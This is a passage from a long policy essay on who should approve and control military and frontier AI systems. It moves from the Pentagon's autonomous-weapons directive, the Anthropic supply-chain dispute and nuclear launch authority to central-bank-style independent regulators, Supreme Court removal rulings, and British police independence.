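The American procedure mixes elements of all three. It is set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. As Lawfare explained, the directive bans no weapons, although many people, including some in the department, believe it does. It only determines which weapons need an extra layer of review, which has two stages.

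| Stage | Who must approve | What they must verify, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"; the weapon keeps to a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stops or asks an operator; a test plan exists; lawyers have completed a preliminary review |
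| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action; engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly; trained operators have clear procedures for switching it off; lawyers have completed a full review |

All three officials must approve at each stage, so any one of them can block a weapon. The under secretaries are civilian political appointees, the Vice Chairman is the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, and no elected official has to sign. Giving a general a veto goes further than Feaver's principle would allow, but the veto rests only on a departmental directive, which a deputy secretary of defense approved and a later deputy secretary could change.

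A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment triggers a new review. This rule is sensible for software, but somebody still has to decide which updates are substantial.

The directive also addresses how much risk is acceptable. Reviewers must see that the weapon's makers have minimised failures. The Department of Defense defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but gives no figure. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who has the most technical remit of the officials involved, is responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, even though this is the most political of the judgements.

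Many weapons do not go to the three reviewers. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by engaging incoming equipment rather than people. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to systems that are not weapons, and the latter presumably include a language model that summarises intelligence for the people who pick targets.

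In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Congress has since addressed waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026, in a provision that LawAI lists among the act's notable parts. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defence secretary must now notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The committees therefore learn of a waiver only after it has been granted.

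Little is known about how the review works in practice. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it, according to Breaking Defense. Either no one had proposed a sufficiently autonomous and lethal weapon by then, or any such weapons had received waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon under review after the 2023 update. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three officials have ever refused a weapon.

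On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In late July Tan (2026) discussed what the update should contain in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

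Some members of Congress feared that the rewrite would weaken the review. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident, hoping that the host country would then close its bases to American forces. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

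Congress's control over the subject is weak in other ways too. Hegseth announced in September that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Creating such a command requires a statute, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes planners who wrote on 30 November that if Congress does not legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

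### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's department spent much of 2026 fighting with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over who may rule out a military use of AI. The armed forces had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Negotiations over how the department could deploy Claude then failed. Anthropic wanted assurances that its technology would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) recounts.

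The department also said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides disagreed about who should decide what the military does, but had no immediate disagreement about what it should do.

In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, which he accused of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. On 3 March Hegseth determined that buying AI from Anthropic posed a supply chain risk. The statute he invoked deals with the danger that someone might sabotage or manipulate a product the government buys. He made a parallel designation under a different law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed almost from the start.

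On 26 March, District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily barred the administration from enforcing its wider ban on Anthropic. On 8 April, three appeal judges in Washington declined to suspend the other designation, although they accepted that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. As a result, according to MeriTalk, Anthropic lost access to Defense Department contracts but could work for other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

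The appeal judges heard the full arguments on 19 May. Sharon Swingle, for the government, said the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. Kelly Dunbar, for the company, answered that a department that does not trust a product can stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports both positions.

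In late August, Lin issued her final decision, holding the designation before her unlawful. Her finding of retaliation drew most of the attention, but her reasoning about the Pentagon's motives is more telling. She thought the department would not have kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it if it had really feared a saboteur, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, responded that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported. Michael's position also makes him one of the officials who review autonomous weapons.

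On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security functions that the department believed the contract authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

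The two decisions are formally compatible because they concern different designations under different laws, but the September ruling matters more to the armed forces in practice. The judges delayed its effective date, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. No later ruling seems to have changed the legal position by early December.

The June memorandum is the government's fullest answer to the question of who decides. In it, the White House bases public trust in the armed forces on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability, from our democratic process" down to the people who carry out the mission. Therefore, no company may be able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, subject to exceptions of up to a year. According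 to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a developer could not withdraw a deployed model even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it.

Anthropic's answer, at least in court, is that a company decides what it will sell and on what terms, a government decides whom to buy from, and neither commands the other. This is more modest than claiming to set military policy.

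The government has the stronger argument about systems already in service. A supplier that can switch off a targeting system during a battle has a power over soldiers' lives that nobody elected it to hold, and all three accounts of civilian control would rule that out. Feaver's "right to be wrong" gives much weaker support for punishing a refusal to sell, because it binds people who have accepted a place in the chain of command, and a company negotiating a contract has not yet done so. The army can go to another developer or build its own model. Katsas's majority found a reasonable fear of manipulation, which is narrower than finding a duty to supply.

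Accepting "all lawful purposes" also involves less deference to the legislature than it seems to. The Constitution, privacy statutes and the law of war all limit what the military may do, but Congress has passed little law specifically on autonomous weapons. The most detailed American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote, can waive and has orders to rewrite. A developer that accepts the phrase is therefore largely accepting whatever the department decides about autonomous weapons. The government would have a much better claim to speak for the voters if Congress enacted Kelly's provision or something stronger.

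### Nuclear launch as a test

Only the president, an elected official, can order the use of American nuclear weapons. An aide stays close by with the war plans and communications equipment. To give the order, the president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code from a card. Officers at a command centre then send a coded message to the launch crews, and land-based missiles can leave within minutes. Two people at a launch site must act together to fire a missile, but the president can give the order without the agreement of the defence secretary, the vice president or Congress.

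Few people think it ideal that a US president can order a nuclear launch alone, which suggests that the case for elected officials cannot rest only on their having won an election. Voters' main sanction is to remove a leader who has chosen badly, and that is of little use after a nuclear war. Insiders have had doubts too. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. In January 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reminded senior officers that the launch procedure included him. Both men were unelected, and they were improvising a second approval that the law does not require.

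*The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* adds that most of the people the decision could affect have no vote in the country that makes it, an objection Scharpf raised about German interest rates. This problem would remain however many Americans had to sign off on the decision.

Defenders of sole authority argue first that there may be no time to get a second person's approval. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, one from a submarine possibly much less, and the president might have under ten minutes to decide. A required co-signer could be dead or out of reach, and an enemy who thought so might be more tempted to strike. They also point out that sole authority is itself a form of civilian control, since Harry Truman insisted on it after 1945 to keep the decision away from the generals. Giving a cabinet secretary a veto would move power from the president, the one person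 the whole country elects, to someone the president appointed.

Feaver offered a subtler defence at a Senate hearing in November 2017. He distinguished between the military waking the president to warn of an attack and the president waking the military, wanting to start a war. In the second case there is time, and the president needs the cooperation of many people who would ask why. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the same hearing that officers must refuse an illegal order.

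The argument from time is strong for retaliation but very weak for a first strike. Feaver's point is accurate as a description, but it makes safety depend on officers hesitating, which is an odd thing for a defender of civilian control to rely on. Kehler's test would not stop an order that was lawful but disastrous. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, both of Columbia University, proposed a small fix in 2018. Before a first strike, the defence secretary would certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general would certify that it was legal, but the president would still decide. A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further by requiring Congress to declare war first.

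The comparison with AI has limits, since Directive 3000.09 concerns the approval of a type of weapon and launch authority concerns an order to fire. Approving an AI weapon takes months or years, and even the release reviews of 2026 allowed up to 30 days. The best defence of sole authority, that there may be no time to collect signatures, therefore doesn't apply when an official approves an AI system. It carries more weight when an official orders a system to stop, because the system may already be doing serious damage. Even then, a wrong decision does harm, as it did to the customers who lost Fable in June, and it would do much more harm to soldiers whose air defences shut down at the wrong moment.

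## The case for an independent expert body: the central bank model and proposals for AI

Elections let voters punish bad decisions after the fact, but they do less to stop a government from breaking a sensible promise when breaking it looks worthwhile. Economists have studied that problem because it seems to explain much of the inflation of the 1970s, and their remedy was a central bank that politicians cannot direct from day to day. People who want an independent body to approve AI systems usually have a similar arrangement in mind.

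### Why a well-meaning government breaks its promises

Suppose a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for levees there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But people can see that once houses are there, the government will prefer paying for levees to letting the houses flood. So they build, and the government pays. The example comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which made *time inconsistency* a central idea in economics. Time inconsistency means that the best plan for the future can stop being the best choice when the future arrives, because by then other people have acted on what they expected.

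The government in this argument wants the same thing as its citizens throughout, and is neither corrupt nor short-sighted. Electing better politicians would therefore not solve the problem, which makes the argument difficult for defenders of elected control.

Inflation has the same structure. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, allowing for the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output goes up. Let π stand for inflation, πᵉ for expected inflation, and y for output relative to its normal level. In the simplest version, y = π − πᵉ. The government dislikes inflation but wants output to be k above normal, perhaps because taxes keep employment too low. It wants to minimise the loss π² + λ(y − k)², where λ is the weight it puts on output.

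If λ = 0.5, k = 4 and people believe a promise of zero inflation, a government that keeps the promise leaves output at its normal level and has a loss of 0.5 × 4² = 8. But while people still expect zero inflation, the government's best choice is to surprise them with a rate of 1.33, which raises output by the same amount and cuts the loss to 5.33.

People can work this out too, so they expect a rate that the government will have no reason to exceed, rather than zero. For any given expectation, the government's best choice is π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ). Setting inflation equal to expected inflation gives π = λk, which is 2 in this example.

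| People expect | Government delivers | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (promise kept) | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | 1.33 (surprise) | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 2 (no credible promise) | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 0 (unexpected restraint) | −2 | 18 |

The government ends up in the third row, although it would prefer the first. It cannot get there by restraint alone, because zero inflation when people expect 2 causes a recession and a loss of 18. Output is the same in the first and third rows, so the extra inflation brings no benefit. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written when the two men won the Nobel prize in economics, points out that policymakers who care more about unemployment get more inflation and no less unemployment. In the example, doubling λ doubles inflation to 4 and leaves output unchanged.

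In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981; journal version 1983), Barro and Gordon used this reasoning to explain how governments actually behave. They describe discretion as a type of rule that gives no guarantees about what the government will do later. The argument for binding a government is that such a guarantee has value, which in the example is the difference between 12 and 8.

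### Giving the decision to someone else

A law fixing the inflation rate would remove the temptation, but it would also prevent a sensible response to an oil shock. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and letting that person set policy without interference. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4. Society's loss, measured with its own λ of 0.5, is 8.16, almost as low as it would be if the promise were kept.

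The drawback of Rogoff's banker appears when a shock hits output after people have set their wages. If the shock would cut output by 3, a government with a λ of 0.5 would let prices rise enough to limit the fall to 2, while Rogoff's banker would accept a fall of about 2.7. The best banker therefore dislikes inflation more than the public does but still cares about output.

Choosing a banker because their values differ from the public's is somewhat undemocratic. Debelle and Fischer prefer an arrangement that avoids this problem, in which elected officials set the goal and the bank chooses the means. They also found that society gains when a central bank commits in advance to an inflation rate, provided that whoever controls taxes and spending behaves reasonably well. Later economists worked out how an inflation target or an incentive contract could hold a banker to such a goal, and New Zealand,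 Sweden and Britain drew on this research when they reformed their central banks. How far independence itself brought inflation down is still disputed.

Even without delegation, a government that will face the same temptation many times may keep its word to protect its reputation, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes.

### A promise to halt an AI release

Suppose officials announce in January that no developer may release a model able to break into well-defended networks unless its safeguards survive a specified set of attacks. By October a company has spent billions of dollars training such a model. Its safeguards fail some of the attacks, but hospitals and banks want the model for defence and a Chinese rival is close behind, so the officials approve the release on easier terms. A developer who foresees this in January has less reason to spend money on safeguards, just as people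 who expect the government to build flood defences later have less reason to avoid building houses on a flood plain.

Companies face the same temptation with the limits they set themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complains in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that developers can revise their own safety commitments whenever they like.

Officials can also be tempted in the opposite direction. In one of the Academy's examples, a government promises low taxes on capital to encourage saving. Once people have saved, a heavy tax can no longer discourage that saving, so the government imposes one. People who expect this save nothing. A developer that trains a model expecting approval runs a similar risk. Officials had reportedly approved Fable 5 before they shut it down in June, so every other developer could see that an approval did not bind the government.

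An independent body could in principle make both refusals and approvals more credible, which gives the AI industry its own reason to want one. The usual argument for central bank independence, which is based on inflation, doesn't include this reason.

The comparison with central banking fails most seriously on measurement. Statisticians publish an inflation rate every month, and anyone can check it against the target. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), two of whom formerly held senior AI posts at the NSA and NIST, find no settled science for assessing frontier models. Models reach the maximum score on existing tests, testers do not report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model. An AI regulator could therefore relax its threshold without anyone being able to prove it. A year without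 a disaster would be little evidence of strict regulation, since disasters might be rare under a lax regulator too.

The gains from breaking the promise also differ between monetary policy and AI. Surprise inflation achieves nothing on average because people come to expect it, so a government loses nothing by giving it up. Releasing a risky model can bring benefits, such as thousands of repaired software flaws, even when people expect the release. An official who relaxes a threshold may be right to do so, especially if the threshold was a guess made before anyone had tested such a model. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the official learned from evidence or gave in to pressure.

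A central bank also has a monopoly over its currency, while a national AI regulator has little control over foreign models or files that people have already downloaded. Kydland and Prescott observe that a law against building on the flood plain would have prevented the problem. The AI equivalent would be a limit on training, which would apply before developers spend the money but would also be hard to enforce on foreign developers.

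The remaining argument supports protecting a published threshold from pressure in the weeks before a launch, but it gives experts no special claim to set that threshold.

### Tucker's tests for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may give such decisions to people voters cannot remove. He supports independent central banks but worried about how much power they had gathered since the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that a legislature should delegate only under certain conditions. AI release meets some of these conditions better than others.

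The legislature must be able to state a goal clearly enough to tell whether the agency has met it. "Keep inflation near 2 per cent" qualifies, but "allow only safe models" leaves the agency to decide what safe means. Congress could be more specific by listing dangers in a statute. ARI's list has five, including offensive hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. With only a list, the agency would still have to decide how much of each danger to accept.

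Tucker also wants society's preferences to be settled before an agency takes over. Hardly anyone wants a model that helps a stranger make nerve gas. But people disagree about how much hacking risk to accept in return for better defences, and in May 2026 the question divided Trump's own supporters.

Delegation should solve a commitment problem, since otherwise ministers could do the job themselves. AI meets this condition reasonably well, because officials and developers both have reasons to abandon a threshold once a valuable model exists.

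An independent AI agency must have tools that are likely to work, and there must be outside experts who can criticise how it uses them. Refusing approval, one such tool, works much less well for open-weight models than for others. Thousands of academic and financial economists see the same data as central banks and can criticise their decisions. Nguyen and colleagues describe AI expertise as increasingly concentrated in private companies, which let outsiders test models one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Many of the people best able to criticise an AI agency would therefore work for the companies it regulates.

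An independent agency should not make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. This limit cannot rule out every side effect, because even central banks move money between savers and borrowers when they change interest rates. A body that only tested models for listed dangers might stay within the limit, but one that drew up customer lists, as officials did for GPT-5.6, would be choosing which companies got a better tool before their competitors.

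The legislature needs to be able to supervise the agency and judge whether the whole scheme is working. Members of Congress had to write to the Commerce Secretary in June to ask which procedures he had followed. Regular public reports would help, although the most important findings might be classified.

Tucker's final condition is that society can give the agency's leaders enough prestige that they want to keep to its mandate. A central banker who lets inflation get out of control loses the respect of their peers. AI evaluation barely exists as a separate profession. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators do not treat the work as a step towards a job at an AI developer.

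By these standards, Congress could defend delegating the narrow judgement of whether a model has a listed dangerous ability and whether its safeguards hold. Delegating the whole decision to release the model would be much harder to defend. Tucker also wants the legislature to decide in advance what happens in an emergency that the mandate does not cover. Nobody had done so before June 2026, when the Commerce Department resorted to export controls.

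### What the Supreme Court left of agency independence

In the United States, Congress may no longer be able to delegate in the way Tucker recommends. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Under its founding statute, a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

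On 29 June 2026, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power, because the Constitution gives that power to one president. They overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected independent agencies. Chief Justice John Roberts added the democratic argument that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

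The justices found that the FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. An agency that could refuse an AI release would need similar powers, so the president could probably fire its heads at will. They could then keep a promise the president wanted to break only until the president replaced them.

The Supreme Court made one exception the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud, without giving her a proper chance to answer them. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years. Five justices let her stay in office while she challenges the removal. They held that governors must receive notice and a chance to respond, that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, and that the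 legal protection against removal is constitutional. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the decision leaves open whether Trump can eventually remove Cook, which will depend largely on the facts about her conduct.

Much of the reasoning in *Cook* resembles Kydland and Prescott's. The Supreme Court recalled that the revolutionary Congress printed money until its currency was almost worthless, then realised it would have to restrain itself by placing the power to create money elsewhere. But the Court based its judgment on history, not on the logic of commitment. The first two national banks, chartered in 1791 and 1816, were largely free of presidential control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule.

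The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers other exceptions. An AI regulator would struggle to find such a precedent, however well it met Tucker's conditions.

Congress still has some procedural tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions rules that stop a commission from acting without a minimum number of members, or without a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. Their effect on AI would depend on what happens when the commission cannot act. A commission with too few members would block every release if developers needed its approval, but none if they could go ahead unless it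 objected.

*Slaughter* also contrasts executive power with powers to investigate and inform, which may not be executive. Congress could perhaps create a body that tests models and publishes the results, and whose members the president could not fire. But that body could not block a model's release.

### Three designs for AI

Current American proposals are modelled on three older institutions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Bank supervisors monitor large banks continuously and can order them to change what they do.

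| | FINRA-style body | FDA-style agency | Standing supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | In Thomas's version, existing industry and independent governors must both approve new board members; the supervising agency can veto them | On the FDA's pattern, the president nominates the head and the Senate confirms | The federal government |
| Who pays | The industry; Thomas would charge providers of computing power | On the FDA's pattern, Congress and the companies that apply | In ARI's version, the federal government, with dedicated funding |
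| Who can refuse | The body, with appeals to the supervising agency and then the courts | The agency, by withholding approval | The regulator; in an emergency, named senior officials for 72 hours, then a court |
| Status | White House reviewing a version in July 2026 | A White House adviser raised the idea in spring 2026; the June order did not adopt it | Blueprint from an advocacy group |

Congress does not seem to have enacted any of them by early December.

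The FINRA model attracted the most support. Thomas (2026) proposed it in April and sets out a detailed version in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Google published a similar plan in June. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. They would take part voluntarily at first, but going through the process would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body under federal supervision and wanted it running by the end of the year. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing a proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal.

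Thomas regards the board as the main source of independence now that the president can fire the heads of agencies. Because the board would belong to a private non-profit body, he expects it to be beyond the president's control. Only the board could remove its governors, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Every developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that only a handful of models now meet, would have to join the body. Models would have to pass the body's tests even for internal use. Foreign developers would have to follow its rules but would have no vote.

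The board would be less independent than this suggests, because the Constitution does not let a private body make binding rules without government approval. Under Thomas's proposal, a supervising agency would therefore approve every rule, and would write its own if the board did not respond adequately to a request. He would build that agency out of CAISI and keep it in the Commerce Department, so a president could not fire the board but could tell the Commerce Secretary to reject its rules. Thomas tries to limit this by requiring the agency to give reasons that a court can review. The arrangement would slow political interference and make it more visible, but the board would still be much less independent than the Federal Reserve.

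An FDA-style agency would put the burden of proof on the developer. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until it has persuaded the agency that the drug is safe and effective. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested treating AI models similarly. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected, and the June executive order provided for voluntary access instead.

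The FDA is a poor example of independence, however, because a president could fire its commissioner at will long before *Slaughter*. It does offer expert staff and a strong default, but its methods depend on clinical trials, which compare the effects of a fixed substance and an alternative on patients. A frontier model has no comparable trial, and its developer may change it every few weeks.

Supervisors would start work before a release. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the power stations they watch, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banking groups. Such staff read internal reports, attend meetings and ask managers how they reached a decision. Peter Wills has argued for this approach to AI and would let supervisors forbid, delay or reverse a deployment. Some of the danger from AI arises before release, as it did in the Hugging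 Face break-in, and supervision suits that feature better than the alternatives do.

ARI combines standing teams of examiners with binding federal standards for each developer's safety rules. The regulator would update these standards regularly but could never allow a lower margin of safety than before, which directly addresses time inconsistency. In an emergency, senior officials could halt training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, a test that the Fable shutdown did not have to meet.

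Supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to see its problems as the company does. They also rely heavily on judgement, which outsiders find hard to check. ARI's published standards reduce that risk, but only to the extent that someone can write good ones.

### Industry money, secrecy and delay

Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA tries to limit industry influence with a board of 12 public governors and 10 from industry, although critics worry that the public members can come to favour the industry over time. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from paying for the work of defining "safe", allowing industry money only for shared testing equipment. Thomas would raise the money from providers of computing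 power, within limits set by statute, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its share.

Who pays for an assessment probably matters less than whether the payer can choose a different assessor. Bond issuers could choose among rating agencies, but an AI developer could not leave a compulsory body. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would restore some choice by using several small private evaluators, each answering to an agency that already knows the field, such as CISA for hacking. It expects competition to improve the tests but concedes that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. ARI would let developers choose one private evaluator for each type of risk only if the government eventually assigned a second.

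Incumbents could also gain from the rules. Thomas would have the supervising agency, not the members, decide which companies must join, because existing members would decide in their own interest.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. But if it published nothing, outsiders would know as little about its decisions as they do about the White House framework. Nguyen and colleagues suggest public ratings, confidential reports for the developer and classified details of dangerous abilities, with intelligence officials advising on the tests but not writing them. Outsiders could then see whether the body had followed its own procedure, but not whether it had judged the danger correctly. In that respect, even a well-designed AI regulator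 would be less open to criticism than a central bank.

Supporters of the FINRA model expect it to move faster than a government agency. Thomas notes that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year and that Congress does not write laws paying civil servants that much. He accepts that in theory Congress could give an ordinary agency the same freedom to hire and make rules, but it has never done so.

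The history of FINRA gives some reason for doubt. As the Cato Institute recounts, Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934, with the SEC able to step in if needed. The results were disappointing, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and punishments. More recently, an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so courts would probably insist on similar protection. The Constitution requires more government supervision of a private body as its power grows, and that supervision slows its decisions.

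Cato replies that the procedure should match the stakes. Private evaluators could update technical standards continuously and give a model with minor faults a provisional certificate. Only a federal agency could block a release, and it would have to act by a fixed deadline. This would speed up most cases, but a disputed refusal would still go to officials whom the president can fire.

All three designs need legislation to work fully. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, and then buy AI only from companies that meet its standards. This could begin quickly, but developers could decline to join, and a president who found the standards inconvenient could stop enforcing them. The stopgap therefore would not solve the original problem of commitment.

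## The case for professionals answerable to the law: police independence and facial recognition

British police chiefs get their independence mostly from judges' rulings, whereas central banks get theirs from legislation. Police independence is meant to stop politicians from choosing whom the police enforce the law against, and the argument for it has little to do with keeping promises.

British police forces also decide for themselves when to use live facial recognition, so they are a working example of professionals authorising a risky AI system for their own use.

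### Lord Denning's doctrine

In the 1960s the Metropolitan Police stopped enforcing part of the gambling law in London's clubs, and Raymond Blackburn, a former MP, asked the courts to make the force resume. The force dropped its policy during the case, so the Court of Appeal did not need to order anything. But in *Regina v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis, Ex parte Blackburn* (1968) one of the judges, Lord Denning, said that any chief constable "is answerable to the law and to the law alone." He said that the chief constable decides whether to pursue an inquiry or make an arrest, and that no minister or police authority may tell him to watch a particular place or prosecute a particular man.

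Denning also left the chief constable to decide where to post officers and which crimes to concentrate on. The argument about fairness does not cover these decisions, since a politician who asks for more patrols against burglary is not singling anybody out. Muir, in *What do we mean by police independence?*, notes that most people accept the narrow version of the doctrine, but that Denning's version implied chief constables need not account for their priorities either. In the 1980s Labour-controlled police authorities demanded more say over how forces handled industrial disputes, above all the miners' strike.

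The law also constrained chief constables less than the phrase "answerable to the law" suggests. Denning thought a court could step in if a chief constable refused to enforce a whole law, for example by never prosecuting small thefts. Otherwise, he said, no court should direct how a chief constable uses the police force.

The doctrine's legal origins are weak. In *The Idea of the Political "Independence" of the Police*, a paper for a public inquiry in Ontario, Stenning reports that almost every legal scholar who has looked carefully at its claimed origins has rejected them. In the early cases, judges had to decide whether a town must pay for a police officer's wrongful act, or whether a government could claim compensation when someone injured an officer. They held that an officer was not legally the "servant" of the body that paid him, partly because local police were enforcing national laws.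 Later judges took this to mean that politicians could not give the police orders. But whether an employer must pay for a worker's mistakes is a different question from whether it may give the worker instructions.

The doctrine gained further support in 1962, when a Royal Commission recommended that chief constables be immune from political influence in particular cases. Muir quotes an academic who said this became "a new principle of the constitution while nobody was looking".

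Most democracies manage without the doctrine of police independence, though its weak pedigree does not make it a bad idea. In Scotland and the United States, prosecutors have traditionally directed criminal investigations. In the Netherlands, the prosecutor directs investigations and the mayor directs the policing of public order, although both usually defer to the police chief on routine matters. Stenning points out that these countries worry about partisan policing as much as England does and have found other ways to prevent it. Because the precedent is thin, anyone who offers the police as a model for authorising AI has to rely on the purpose of their independence.

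### Control and accountability

Stenning separates control, the power to tell the police what to do, from accountability for what they have done. Much of the confusion about police independence comes from conflating the two. He draws them as two axes, so a force can be high on one and low on the other. Some defenders of police independence want freedom from both, but Stenning calls a force independent only if nobody directs it and it must account fully for its decisions.

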